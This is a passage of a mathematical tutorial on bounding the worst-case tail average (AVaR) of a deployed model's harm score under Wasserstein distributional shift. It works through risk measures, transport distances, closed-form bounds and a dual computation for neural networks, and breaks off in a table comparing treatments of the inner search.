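# Bounding tail risks of deployed models under Wasserstein distributional shift

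## Rare harms, tail averages and the distance between distributions

A Wasserstein tail-risk bound is an upper limit on how badly a machine-learning model can behave in its worst cases after release, when its inputs differ from the inputs used in testing. It combines the tail average, a measure from finance that averages the worst few per cent of outcomes, with the Wasserstein distance, a measure from the mathematics of transport of how far apart two distributions of inputs are. An analyst chooses a distance and calculates the highest tail average that any distribution within that distance of the tested one could produce.

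Ordinary testing can miss rare harms partly because it uses too few queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that a typical evaluation set for a large language model has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. If one query in 100,000 draws out a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including any such query, while a billion queries in deployment would include about 10,000.

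The inputs also change. A distribution is the set of possible inputs together with the probability of each. The test set comes from an evaluation distribution, while the deployed model receives inputs from a deployment distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ, and that data from a beta test only partly correct the mismatch because they cannot capture changes over time. In their own forecasts, they assume the two distributions are the same, which lets them study the problem of size without addressing the mismatch.

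That mismatch can be serious even for simple objects. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs. A car may meet signs that are tilted, half hidden or on LED panels, as well as signs it should ignore, such as one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer. Each is rare, and a test set can easily contain none of them.

### Averaging over the worst cases

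To quantify harm, an evaluator needs a harm score, a number that rates how bad the model's behaviour is on one input, with higher meaning worse. Here are invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, for two models on ten equally likely inputs. Each row runs from the mildest case to the worst.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
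| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

The models have the same mean, but few people would call them equally safe. Model A is mildly annoying on every input. Model B is harmless on half of its inputs but reaches the top of the scale on one, and its good behaviour elsewhere offsets that case in the average.

A natural fix is to use a quantile, which finance calls the value-at-risk. For a tail fraction β, the value-at-risk is the lowest score that at most a share β of cases exceed. (Many finance texts label it by its confidence level, so β = 0.05 appears as 95%.) With β = 0.2, the tail is the worst fifth of cases. Two of Model A's ten scores and two of Model B's lie above 2, so both models have a value-at-risk of 2. The value-at-risk shows where the tail begins but not how bad the scores beyond that point are, so Model B's would still be 2 if its top score were 10,000.

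The average value-at-risk (AVaR), also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, is the mean score among the worst β share of cases. At β = 0.2 it is (3 + 3)/2 = 3 for Model A and (6 + 10)/2 = 8 for Model B, which shows the difference between the models. AVaR becomes the plain mean as β rises to 1 and approaches the highest score that has any real chance of occurring as β falls to 0.

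The tail boundary can cut through a case. With β = 0.25, the worst quarter of ten inputs is two and a half inputs, so the right answer for Model B counts half of the third-worst case: (10 + 6 + ½ × 2)/2.5 = 6.8. Averaging only the scores strictly above the value-at-risk gives 8, and averaging all scores at or above it gives 6. In the lecture slides *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, Uryasev works through similar cases with four and six scenarios and calls these two averages "upper" and "lower" CVaR. All three versions coincide on smooth distributions, but a test set is never smooth in this sense because it consists of finitely many scores. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) develop the right measure for such data in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

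The same two mathematicians gave AVaR a formula that avoids sorting and splitting altogether:

AVaR = min over u of { u + E[(score − u)₊] / β }

Here E is the expected value, and (score − u)₊ is the amount by which the score exceeds u, or zero if it does not. Raising u by a small step adds that step to the first term and subtracts the step times P(score > u)/β from the second. The total therefore stops falling once the share of cases above u has dropped to β, which happens when u reaches the value-at-risk. At that point the total is the value-at-risk plus the average excess over it within the tail, so the formula gives the tail mean.

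For Model B at β = 0.2, the expression equals 0 + 2/0.2 = 10 at u = 0 and 1 + 1.5/0.2 = 8.5 at u = 1. At u = 2, the value-at-risk, it reaches its minimum of 2 + 1.2/0.2 = 8, which is the AVaR. It stays at 8 until u = 6, because no scores lie between 2 and 6, and then rises to 10 at u = 10. Any u gives a value at or above the true AVaR, so a careless minimisation cannot understate it.

AVaR also behaves better than the quantile when risks add up. Suppose two models run side by side, and each independently does harm of size 10 on 4% of days and no harm otherwise. At β = 0.05, each has a value-at-risk of 0. But at least one of them does harm on 7.84% of days, so the value-at-risk of the total is 10, which exceeds the sum of the separate values. The AVaR of each model is 8, and that of the total is about 10.3, which is below the sum of 16. Risk theorists call a measure coherent if the risk of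 a total never exceeds the sum of the separate risks and the measure also meets some simple rules about ordering, shifting and scaling. Value-at-risk is not coherent in general, as *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) stresses. The paper adds that some definitions of expected shortfall also lose coherence when the loss distribution has jumps, which is another reason to count the split case properly.

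### AVaR as a first, limited guard against shift

AVaR is directly relevant to deployment, where the distribution of inputs can change, because AVaR at β equals the highest mean harm over all distributions that multiply the probability of any input by at most 1/β. For example, Model B's AVaR of 8 is the mean harm it would cause if it received only its two worst inputs, each with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this equivalence to train language models, taking the worst case over all subpopulations that make up at least a given share of the training text.

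In their experiments, they trained on a mixture of Yelp reviews and newswire text. They then tested on Yelp reviews alone, which are a subpopulation of the training data, and on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which resemble Yelp reviews but are not part of that data. A refined version of the method, which takes the worst case over topics rather than single sentences, improved results on both. The theory covers only the Yelp reviews, because a worst case over subpopulations gives no guarantee for text outside the training distribution, however similar that text is. Extending a guarantee to the hotel reviews requires a notion of similarity between inputs.

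### Moving probability

The Wasserstein distance provides that notion. Suppose we describe each road scene a driving model encounters only by its rainfall in millimetres per hour. In the test set, half of the scenes are dry and half have 1 mm/h of rain. In use, half are dry, 40% have 1 mm/h and 10% have 5 mm/h, a level absent from the test set.

Moving a probability of 0.1 from 1 mm to 5 mm turns the evaluation distribution into the deployment distribution. Multiplying the probability moved by the distance gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Another plan moves 0.1 from the dry scenes to 5 mm and refills the dry scenes with 0.1 from 1 mm, for a total of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest total among all such plans, here 0.4. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes the calculation as reshaping one pile of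 dirt into another, which is why computer scientists often call the result the earth mover's distance. Gaspard Monge posed the underlying transport problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich put it into its modern form in 1942.

The example relied on a ground metric, the chosen measure of how far apart two single inputs are. Here it was the difference in rainfall. Any metric will do if it is symmetric, is zero only between identical inputs, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. Write d(x, y) for the ground metric. The Wasserstein distance of order p between distributions P and Q is then

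Wₚ(P, Q) = ( min over plans of E[d(x, y)ᵖ] )^(1/p)

where a plan states how much probability travels from each x to each y. Order 1 charges in proportion to distance. Order 2 charges by the square, so that long moves become disproportionately expensive, and takes the square root of the total at the end. Order infinity is the limiting case, in which only the longest move counts and the amount of probability that makes it is irrelevant.

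The Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains all distributions within distance δ of the evaluation distribution. The order of the Wasserstein distance determines which shifts fit inside the ball. The table below gives the distance between the two rainfall distributions at each order, and then which shifts fit in a ball of radius 1 mm.

| Order | Distance in the example | Largest share of scenes that can move by 4 mm | Furthest that all scenes can move together |
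|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.4 | 25% | 1 mm |
| p = 2 | 1.26 | 6.25% | 1 mm |
| p = ∞ | 4 | none | 1 mm |

The entries in the third column come from the following calculation. If a share ε of the probability moves a distance D, the Wasserstein distance of order p is D × ε^(1/p), which stays within δ as long as ε is at most (δ/D)ᵖ. A higher order therefore allows a smaller share of the probability to move far. If all of the probability moves by the same small amount, the Wasserstein distance equals that amount at every order.

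For the same radius, then, the ball shrinks as p grows. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) proves this in general. The main step is that, for any fixed plan, the root-mean-square distance travelled is at least the mean distance, and the maximum is at least as large as either. The Wasserstein distance therefore never falls as p rises, and every distribution in the order-2 ball also lies in the order-1 ball of the same radius. A radius is hard to interpret without its order, since "within 1 mm" admits the example's 5 mm downpours at order 1 but excludes them at order 2.

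A ball can also include distributions that contain impossible inputs. For example, the definition so far allows a plan to move dry scenes to a rainfall of −1 mm. The usual remedy is to restrict the ball to distributions on a set of possible inputs, so that the worst case doesn't depend on impossible ones.

### Why not a divergence?

The most common alternatives to the Wasserstein distance are divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same inputs. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, the sum over inputs of Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)). If the share of dry scenes rises from 50% to 90% and the share with 1 mm of rain falls from 50% to 10%, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.37. If the new distribution also gives even a tiny probability to 5 mm, the divergence is infinite, because the evaluation distribution has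 P = 0 there. So no Kullback–Leibler ball with a finite radius around the evaluation distribution contains the deployment distribution of the rainfall example.

The same thing happens if the new scenes have 1.1 mm of rain instead of 5 mm, because the divergence does not depend on how close 1.1 is to 1. The order-1 Wasserstein distance for that shift is 0.01. The main reason to prefer a transport distance when new inputs are the concern is that it allows them and increases with how far they are from the original inputs.

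A divergence called total variation does allow new inputs, and Kuhn and colleagues show in their survey that it is a transport cost that assigns the same cost to every move, whatever its length. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 lets an adversary replace a tenth of all inputs with anything. Such a ball suits contamination, where a small share of inputs is arbitrary and the rest stay as they were. It suits gradual drift poorly, because if every scene gets slightly wetter, the total-variation distance can reach its maximum of 1 even though each scene has barely changed. Kullback–Leibler balls suit cases where the test set already contains every kind of input and only the proportions are uncertain.

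### The worst tail average in the ball

The two halves of the method developed separately. In finance, Philippe Artzner and three colleagues set out the axioms of coherent risk measures in 1999, and Rockafellar and Uryasev published their formula a year later. Operations researchers were meanwhile studying decisions under an uncertain distribution, a field now known as distributionally robust optimization. In their survey, Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 analysed how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. However, very different distributions can share a mean and variance, and researchers later turned to balls of adjustable size around a reference distribution. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal introduced balls based on transport cost in 2007, for investment portfolios with finitely many possible outcomes. Around 2018,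 several groups showed that many such problems, even those with a continuum of possible outcomes, reduce to convex programs, which computers solve efficiently.

Transport distance is convenient for bounding harm because it converts directly into a limit on the change in mean harm. Suppose that the harm score can change by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between inputs. A shift with transport distance δ can then change the mean score by at most L × δ, as Kuhn and colleagues derive in their 2019 tutorial. Let the driving model's harm score equal the rainfall, so that L = 1. The mean harm is 0.5 on the evaluation distribution and 0.9 on the deployment distribution, a rise of 0.4, which is exactly the limit. Over the worst tenth of scenes, the average harm (AVaR at β = 0.1) rises much more, from 1 to 5, because a shift can fall entirely in the tail, as this one does.

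The quantity to bound is therefore the worst-case AVaR:

worst-case AVaR = sup over all Q with Wₚ(Q, P) ≤ δ of AVaR of the harm score under Q

where P is the evaluation distribution and sup denotes the least upper limit. At δ = 0 this is the nominal AVaR, the tail average on the evaluation distribution itself. If the deployment distribution lies somewhere in the ball, its AVaR cannot exceed the worst-case value, whichever member of the ball it turns out to be. For well-behaved scores a closed-form bound exists, made up of the nominal AVaR and a term that grows with the radius.

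To compute a bound, the user must choose a ground metric, a radius and a tail fraction. The metric is probably the hardest to defend. A metric based on rainfall alone would put an empty road and a crowded crossing at distance zero if the same rain fell on both, and a harm score that differed between them would then have no finite Lipschitz constant L. For text, the metric could count changed words or compare numerical representations of meaning, and these two choices can give very different neighbours for the same prompt. The radius has meaning only in the metric's units, and it must cover both the error from finite sampling and the real change expected in use.

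The tail fraction β reflects how cautious one wishes to be, but the size of the test set limits how small it can usefully be. With 1,000 test inputs and β = 0.01, the estimated nominal AVaR is the average of the ten highest scores. At β = 0.0001, the tail amounts to a tenth of one input, so the estimate is the highest score that happened to be in the test set.

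## A graded harm score: the bound worked out by hand

The worst-case AVaR is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, but it can be calculated by hand for a graded harm score, which can take any value on a scale instead of just pass or fail. It is easiest to start with a ball of distributions of scores and leave out the inputs. Each case is then a single number, the ground metric is the absolute difference between two scores, and δ has the same units as the score.

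We can picture the search over the ball as an adversary who uses a transport budget of δ to raise AVaR as far as possible. A harmful shift doesn't require a real adversary, since a change of season or of customers can produce one.

### Spending the budget on the tail

AVaR depends only on the worst β share of cases, so raising a score outside the tail uses budget without raising AVaR, unless the case enters the tail. Suppose the adversary raises every tail case by the same amount c and leaves all other cases alone. A share β of the probability then moves a distance c, and the Wasserstein distance of order p between the old and new distributions is c × β^(1/p). Using the whole budget δ gives c = δ/β^(1/p). Every score in the tail rises by c, so AVaR also rises by c.

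Model A's two worst scores, of the ten in the earlier table, are both 3, so its nominal AVaR at β = 0.2 is 3. With p = 1 and radius δ = 0.2, the two worst scores can each rise by 0.2/0.2 = 1, which brings AVaR to 4. With p = 2 and the same radius, they can each rise by only 0.2/√0.2 ≈ 0.45.

No other plan does better. Any distribution in the ball can be reached from the evaluation distribution by an optimal transport plan, and the cases that form the worst β share after the move can be traced back to where they started.

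- Their original scores average at most the nominal AVaR, because no group of that size averages more.
- Moving this group costs β times the group's mean of (distance)ᵖ, which cannot exceed the full budget δᵖ. The group's mean of (distance)ᵖ is therefore at most δᵖ/β.
- A mean distance never exceeds the p-th root of the mean p-th power, so the group moved by at most δ/β^(1/p) on average.

The new AVaR is thus at most the nominal AVaR plus δ/β^(1/p), which is what the simple plan achieves. For a score without an upper limit:

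worst-case AVaR = nominal AVaR + δ/β^(1/p)

At p = ∞ no case may move by more than δ, so the added term is just δ.

Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, proved a result of this kind for investment portfolios. Kuhn and colleagues credit them with being the first to study worst-case risk over Wasserstein balls of general order. *A note on robust convex risk measures* (2024) extends the idea beyond AVaR by deriving closed forms for a wide family of risk measures when the ball surrounds the loss itself, as it does here.

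We divide by β^(1/p) because AVaR averages over only the worst fraction β of cases. At p = 1 and β = 0.01, each unit of budget adds 100 units to AVaR, because the adversary can take a change that would be tiny if spread over all cases and concentrate it on 1% of them. The added term keeps growing as β shrinks, so it matters most for very rare losses.

### From scores to inputs

A tester can rarely justify a radius measured in harm. Claiming that the deployment scores will lie within 0.002 of the test scores assumes most of what the test was meant to establish. Changes in the inputs are easier to reason about because the tester can measure whether the rain got heavier or the prompts got longer.

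The Lipschitz constant L connects the two. A plan that moves the inputs at a cost of δ moves the scores at a cost of at most L × δ, so the new scores lie in a score ball of that radius. The earlier formula then gives

worst-case AVaR ≤ nominal AVaR + L × δ/β^(1/p)

This inequality holds at every order and for a score of any shape, provided that L is an upper limit on the score's steepness over all the inputs a shift can reach. A tester who estimates L from the steepest slope between any two test inputs may set it too low, and so get an unsound bound, because the score can change more steeply between or beyond those inputs.

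Kuhn and colleagues prove that the inequality becomes an equality when the order is 1, the inputs may lie anywhere in a d-dimensional space, and the score is convex as well as Lipschitz. A convex function curves upwards or runs straight, so once it starts to rise in some direction, it never flattens out.

A variant of the rainfall example shows what the equality involves. Let the harm score be zero up to 5 mm/h of rain and then rise by 1 for each further millimetre, and let every test scene be dry. Then L = 1 and the nominal AVaR is 0. With β = 0.1, p = 1 and δ = 1 mm, the formula gives 10. Shifting the worst tenth of scenes by 10 mm, as in the simple plan, produces an AVaR of only 5, because the first 5 mm do no harm. But the adversary can move fewer scenes further:

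| Share of scenes moved | New rainfall | Harm score there | AVaR at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 mm/h | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 mm/h | 95 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 mm/h | 995 | 9.95 |

Each row uses the same budget, and the AVaR approaches 10 without reaching it. The proof by Kuhn and colleagues likewise moves a shrinking share of the probability further and further in the direction of steepest increase. The equality is true, but it depends on inputs that will never occur in practice, and a tester who restricts the ball to plausible rainfall gets a lower worst case.

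At order 2, a convex score does not guarantee that the bound equals the true worst case, because distances are squared and long moves count for more. In the same example the formula gives 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16, while the true worst case is 0.5, which the adversary reaches by moving 1% of the scenes to 10 mm/h. The bound is still sound but more than six times too high. For orders strictly between 1 and infinity, Kuhn and colleagues prove equality for linear scores, where each unit of distance in the worst direction adds the same harm from any starting point.

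The order-1 result also covers weighted averages of AVaR at several tail fractions. An evaluator who gives half the weight to the worst 1% of cases and half to the worst 10% adds Lδ × (100 + 10)/2 = 55Lδ to the nominal figure. The true worst case is no lower than this, because a single shift can raise both tail averages at once by moving a tiny share of inputs very far, which places them in both tails.

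### A portfolio as the linear case

The loss on an investment portfolio is linear: it is the sum over assets of the weight of each asset times the loss on that asset. Suppose the ground metric adds up the absolute differences in loss across the assets, and p = 1. Moving the loss on one asset by one unit costs 1 and changes the portfolio's loss by that asset's weight. The adversary gets most for the money from the asset with the largest weight, so L is the largest weight in absolute value:

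worst-case AVaR = nominal AVaR + (δ/β) × largest weight

With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, a portfolio split 70/30 between two assets has an added term of 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, or 1.4% of the investor's wealth. An even split has an added term of 1.0%.

The measure of concentration depends on the ground metric. With straight-line distance, for instance, the square root of the sum of the squared weights replaces the largest weight. Such a quantity is called the dual norm of the weights. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) states the order-1 formula with a dual norm and presents it as a special case of a theorem that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn published in 2018.

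The formula explains the title of the paper by Pflug and colleagues. When the weights of N assets sum to 1, the largest weight is smallest if every asset gets 1/N. As the radius grows, the added term outweighs the nominal AVaR, and the investor who minimises the worst case ends up with an equal split, whatever the historical data. Pflug and colleagues tested this on seven indices, among them US shares, US Treasury bonds, gold and Japanese shares, using 151 weekly returns from 2007 to 2010. At order 1 the equal split became optimal at a radius of 0.026, well below the 0.0734 at which their theorem guarantees it. They do not recommend the equal split as a general strategy. In a backtest by Noguer i Alonso on 25 Dow Jones stocks, however, it earned a higher Sharpe ratio (return per unit of volatility) than every distributional method he tried.

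A similar trade-off arises between two machine-learning models. Suppose Model C has a nominal AVaR of 0.20 at β = 0.01 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, while Model D has a nominal AVaR of 0.25 and a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. At order 1 the bounds are 0.20 + 100δ for C and 0.25 + 50δ for D. C has the smaller bound on the test distribution, but D has the smaller bound once δ exceeds 0.001 because it is less sensitive to shift. At δ = 0.002, for example, the bounds are 0.40 for C and 0.35 for D. C may still have the lower true worst case if its bound is loose and D's is tight.

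### A score with a top mark

Most harm scores have a maximum. If a grader scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful), AVaR cannot exceed 1 under any shift. The equality for convex scores doesn't help here, because a convex function that rises anywhere keeps rising without limit in that direction. A convex score with a maximum, defined on the whole space, would therefore have to be constant.

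For a ball on the scores themselves, the order-1 case still has an exact answer. Dividing Model B's scores by ten gives two worst cases of 0.6 and 1.0 and a nominal AVaR of 0.8 at β = 0.2. The case at 1.0 can't rise, but at order 1 this doesn't hurt the adversary, because only the total distance matters. A budget of 0.02 raises the case at 0.6 to 0.8, since 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and AVaR becomes 0.9, which matches the uncapped formula, 0.8 + 0.02/0.2.

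The adversary can keep shifting the budget to tail cases that still have room until the whole tail sits at 1. Filling the tail costs β × (1 − nominal AVaR), here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Beyond that point extra budget has no effect. So for p = 1 and a ball on scores between 0 and 1:

worst-case AVaR = the smaller of 1 and nominal AVaR + δ/β

At higher orders, the cap does limit how far the adversary can raise AVaR. With p = 2 and the same radius of 0.02, the uncapped formula adds 0.045 to Model B's AVaR. But only the tail case at 0.6 can move, and using the whole budget on it raises its score by 0.063 and AVaR by 0.032. So for p above 1, the smaller of 1 and the uncapped value is an upper bound, which is exact if every tail case has room for the full shift of δ/β^(1/p).

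When the ball is on the inputs, the worst case can fall below the formula well before it nears the maximum, even at order 1. In *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) show that, for a bounded loss on finitely many states, the worst-case mean (AVaR at β = 1) equals the mean plus L × δ up to a threshold, then rises more and more slowly towards the largest loss. In their numerical test, five states in a row have losses of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 100, and the linear formula is exact only up to a radius of 0.1.

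The reason lies in the losses. Moving probability from the fourth state to the fifth gains 92 per unit of distance, and this steepest step sets L. Once the fourth state is empty, the next best move is from the third state to the fifth, which gains 96 over two steps, or 48 per unit. The formula still uses 92. A single steep step between two inputs can therefore inflate the bound for the whole model, even if few inputs lie near that step.

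### One radius at three orders

Now take a score between 0 and 1 with L = 1, a test set of 10,000 inputs, and a worst 100 that average 0.20. At β = 0.01 the nominal AVaR is then 0.20. With p = 1 and δ = 0.002, the bound is

0.20 + 0.002/0.01 = 0.40

One shift of this size raises the scores of the worst 100 cases by 0.2 each. The total distance is 20, or 0.002 per input across 10,000 inputs. If all 100 cases score 0.20, the adversary can instead raise 25 of them to 1.0 and leave the other 75 unchanged. That also uses a total distance of 25 × 0.8 = 20, and the tail again averages 0.40. So a shift that raises the mean score by only 0.002 can double the average harm in the worst 1%.

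Reducing β to 0.001 makes the added term 2. The scale ends at 1, so the bound is vacuous whatever the nominal AVaR of the worst ten inputs may be. Other orders give quite different figures for the same radius:

| Tail fraction | Added term, p = 1 | Added term, p = 2 | Added term, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| β = 0.001 | 2 | 0.063 | 0.002 |

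Each order admits different shifts, as in the rainfall example, so a useful number in the bottom row is not a good reason to choose the order that gives it. At order 1, a radius of 0.002 allows 0.2% of cases to go from a score of 0 to a score of 1, twice as many as it takes to fill the worst 0.1%. At order 2, the same radius allows only four cases in a million to do so.

Suppose that 0.2% of queries in deployment turn from harmless to maximally harmful. The distance of this shift is 0.002 at order 1, about 0.045 at order 2 and 1 at order infinity. To cover the shift at order 2, an analyst must set the radius to 0.045, which makes the added term 0.045/√0.001 ≈ 1.4 at β = 0.001. This bound is vacuous too, as it should be, because the shift fills the tail with top scores.

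Order 1 is far too pessimistic for a shift that raises every score slightly. If every score rises by 0.002, the distance is 0.002 at all three orders and AVaR rises by 0.002. The order-infinity formula gives exactly this rise, while the order-1 formula at β = 0.001 gives a thousand times as much. Choosing p therefore amounts to claiming either that deployment will change a few inputs drastically or that it will change many inputs slightly. Only knowledge of the deployment can support that claim, because the arithmetic is correct at all three orders.

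### What the worst case looks like

The derivation also gives the worst-case distributions, which *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) characterises for uncapped scores with a continuous distribution. For finite orders above 1, exactly one distribution attains the worst case. It leaves every score up to the value-at-risk unchanged and raises every score above it by the same amount, δ/β^(1/p). At order 1, this distribution still attains the worst case, but so do others, because the adversary can divide the same total distance unevenly within the tail.

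When the block moves up, it leaves a gap in the scale. In one of Deo's illustrations, β is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, so at order 1 the tail moves up by 100 units and the gap is that wide. Real shifts rarely look like this. Heavier rain, for example, would produce more moderate harms as well as more severe ones. The ball limits only how far probability moves, not whether the result is plausible, so a bound can be exact for its ball and still describe a shift that no one expects.

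Even so, the worst case is useful to a tester. Kuhn and colleagues note that worst-case distributions show a decision-maker how a choice performs under the most challenging conditions, which is the essence of stress testing. In the example with β = 0.01 and δ = 0.002, the tester could take the 100 worst test inputs and look for realistic variations that lie, on average, within a distance of 0.2. If many of them raise the score by nearly that much, the bound of 0.40 is close to something that could happen. If none do, the Lipschitz constant may greatly overstate how fast the score changes near the model's failures, and a closer analysis could lower the bound. An unsuccessful search proves nothing by itself, though, because the tester may have missed the bad variations.

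For a linear score, the tester also learns which direction to search. The order-1 worst case of Pflug and colleagues changes only the asset or assets with the largest weight, and only in the tail scenarios. The equivalent for a model is to vary only the features to which the harm score responds most strongly.

Worst cases can also include inputs that are absent from the test set. Ganguly and Křetínský add a disaster that has zero probability under the nominal distribution. When they raise its loss from 50 to 1,000, the worst mean loss over a Wasserstein ball of fixed radius rises by 807.5. For the mean to rise that much, the final worst case must put at least 85% of its probability on the disaster, so the radius in this test was very large. Still, the worst-case mean reflects a danger that no test input displayed, but only because someone included the disaster in the list of possible states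 and gave it a loss.

When the score isn't convex, the worst test inputs are a poor place to start. Suppose the worst of ten test inputs scores 0.5, and the nearest input with a higher score is 10 units away. Another test input scores 0.1 but lies 0.2 units from an input that scores 1. At β = 0.1 and p = 1, moving the milder case there shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and raises AVaR from 0.5 to 1. Moving the worst case to a higher score would take a shift of 1, fifty times as large. A tester who varied only the worst input would therefore miss the smaller, more harmful shift. To catch it, the tester has to weigh the harm each move would add against its distance, for every test input. Duality is a way to organise that comparison, and the harm score of a neural network usually requires it.

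## A neural network: computing the bound when the loss is complicated

The harm score of a neural network is rarely convex, and its steepest slope is hard to find. In the dual form of the problem, each test input may move anywhere, but the tester sets a penalty per unit of distance and subtracts the total penalty from the harm score.

### A price on distance

Start with the mean of any score g. Suppose a shift moves each test input x to a new input y, and the mean of d(x, y)ᵖ is at most δᵖ, so that the shift stays inside the ball. For any price λ ≥ 0, the new mean of g splits into two parts:

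- the mean of g(y) − λ d(x, y)ᵖ, which is the score after the charge
- λ times the mean of d(x, y)ᵖ, which adds the charge back and is at most λδᵖ

The first part is largest when each input x moves to the point y where g(y) − λ d(x, y)ᵖ is highest. So the mean under any shift in the ball is at most λδᵖ + E[sup over y of (g(y) − λ d(x, y)ᵖ)]. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) prove this inequality in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, even for transport costs that are not metrics.

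The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula extends it to the tail. Write ℓ for the harm score. For any u, AVaR is at most u + E[(ℓ − u)₊]/β, so we can put (ℓ − u)₊ in place of g:

worst-case AVaR = min over u and λ ≥ 0 of { u + [ λδᵖ + E sup over y of ( (ℓ(y) − u)₊ − λ d(x, y)ᵖ ) ] / β }

u is a guess at where the tail begins, and only harm beyond u counts. λ is the penalty per unit of transport, so λδᵖ is the penalty for using the whole transport budget. The supremum is the largest value, over all ways of moving one test input, of the harm beyond u minus the penalty for the move. E averages these values over the evaluation distribution. Dividing by β accounts for the harm being concentrated in the tail.

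The argument so far shows only that the right-hand side is never too low, and equality needs further assumptions. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Al Taha and Bitar (2026) adapt an earlier theorem to state equality for order 2. They assume that the mean harm stays finite across the ball and that the score takes the higher value wherever it jumps. At order infinity, every input may move up to δ without penalty, so the worst-case AVaR is the AVaR of the highest scores within δ of each test input.

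We can apply the formula to the ten test inputs from the end of the last section. The worst scores 0.5 and is 10 units from anything worse, while a milder one scores 0.1 but is 0.2 units from an input that scores 1. Let the other eight be mild and far from anything bad, and take β = 0.1, p = 1 and δ = 0.01. With u = 0.5 and λ = 2.5, moving the milder input to the one that scores 1 raises its excess over u from 0 to 0.5 but adds a penalty of 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the net gain is zero. No other move has a positive net gain, so the bound is 0.5 + (2.5 × 0.01)/0.1 = 0.75.

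A real shift achieves this bound. The budget of 0.01 is enough to move half of the milder input's probability, which fills half of the tail with a score of 1 and leaves the other half at 0.5. With a lower multiplier of 1, the gain in score from moving exceeds the penalty, while a higher multiplier of 4 gives the budget too much weight. Both give a sound but loose bound of 0.9. The closed form is looser still. The score rises by 0.9 over 0.2 units, so L is at least 4.5 and the bound is at least 0.95.

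### The algorithm on a test set

The inner search seems to depend on both u and λ, but an input can always stay where it is at no cost, so the tester can leave u out of the search. Define the priced score of a test input x as the highest value of ℓ(y) − λ d(x, y)ᵖ over all y. The supremum in the formula is then just the excess of the priced score over u, and minimising over u turns the formula into

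worst-case AVaR = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδᵖ/β + AVaR of the priced scores }

On a test set, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the ground metric, the order p, the radius δ, the tail fraction β and the set of possible inputs.
2. Choose a price λ. For each test input, search for the highest ℓ(y) − λ d(x, y)ᵖ and record an upper limit on it.
3. Average the worst β share of the recorded values, counting a split case in part.
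4. Add λδᵖ/β.
5. Repeat with other prices and keep the lowest total.

Step 5 is easy because the total is a convex function of λ, so any local minimum is also the global one. Trying only a coarse list of λ values loosens the bound somewhat, but the bound stays valid because every λ gives a valid bound. Step 2 is hard. With 10,000 test inputs and 20 values of λ, it requires 200,000 separate searches through the input space of a neural network, and the recorded values must never be too low.

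### When the search misses something

Most programs search with gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the input a little in the direction that raises the objective fastest. It stops at a local maximum, a point higher than those around it but perhaps not the highest overall. Suppose gradient ascent never finds the input that scores 1 near the milder case in the example with ten inputs. A high price then seems unnecessary, so step 5 lowers it almost to zero and the program reports a worst case of about 0.5 instead of the true 0.75. Minimising over prices makes such mistakes worse because it favours the prices at which the missed input mattered most.

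More starting points help, but they don't make the result a guarantee. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed number of random draws, there is a model whose failures are so rare that the search will almost certainly miss them all.

An attack (a search for bad inputs) can still give a lower bound on the worst-case AVaR. If the tester moves probability to the bad inputs it found and stays within the budget, the resulting distribution is in the ball, so the worst-case AVaR is at least as high as that distribution's AVaR. The gap between this lower bound and a sound upper bound is the remaining uncertainty about the worst case. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives such a lower bound for the mean loss. Suppose an attack finds a point at distance t ≥ δ from a test input where the score is higher by g. Moving a share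 (δ/t)ᵖ of that input's probability there raises its contribution by (δ/t)ᵖ × g, and the tester can do the same for every test input.

For the ceiling, the tester has to replace the open-ended search with something that cannot come out too low. The options differ in soundness and in whether their published form concerns the mean or the tail:

| Treatment of the inner search | Sound? | Published form |
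|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on an arbitrary score | No | Mean loss |
| Gradient ascent on a smooth score at a high price | Yes, given a valid limit on curvature | Mean loss |
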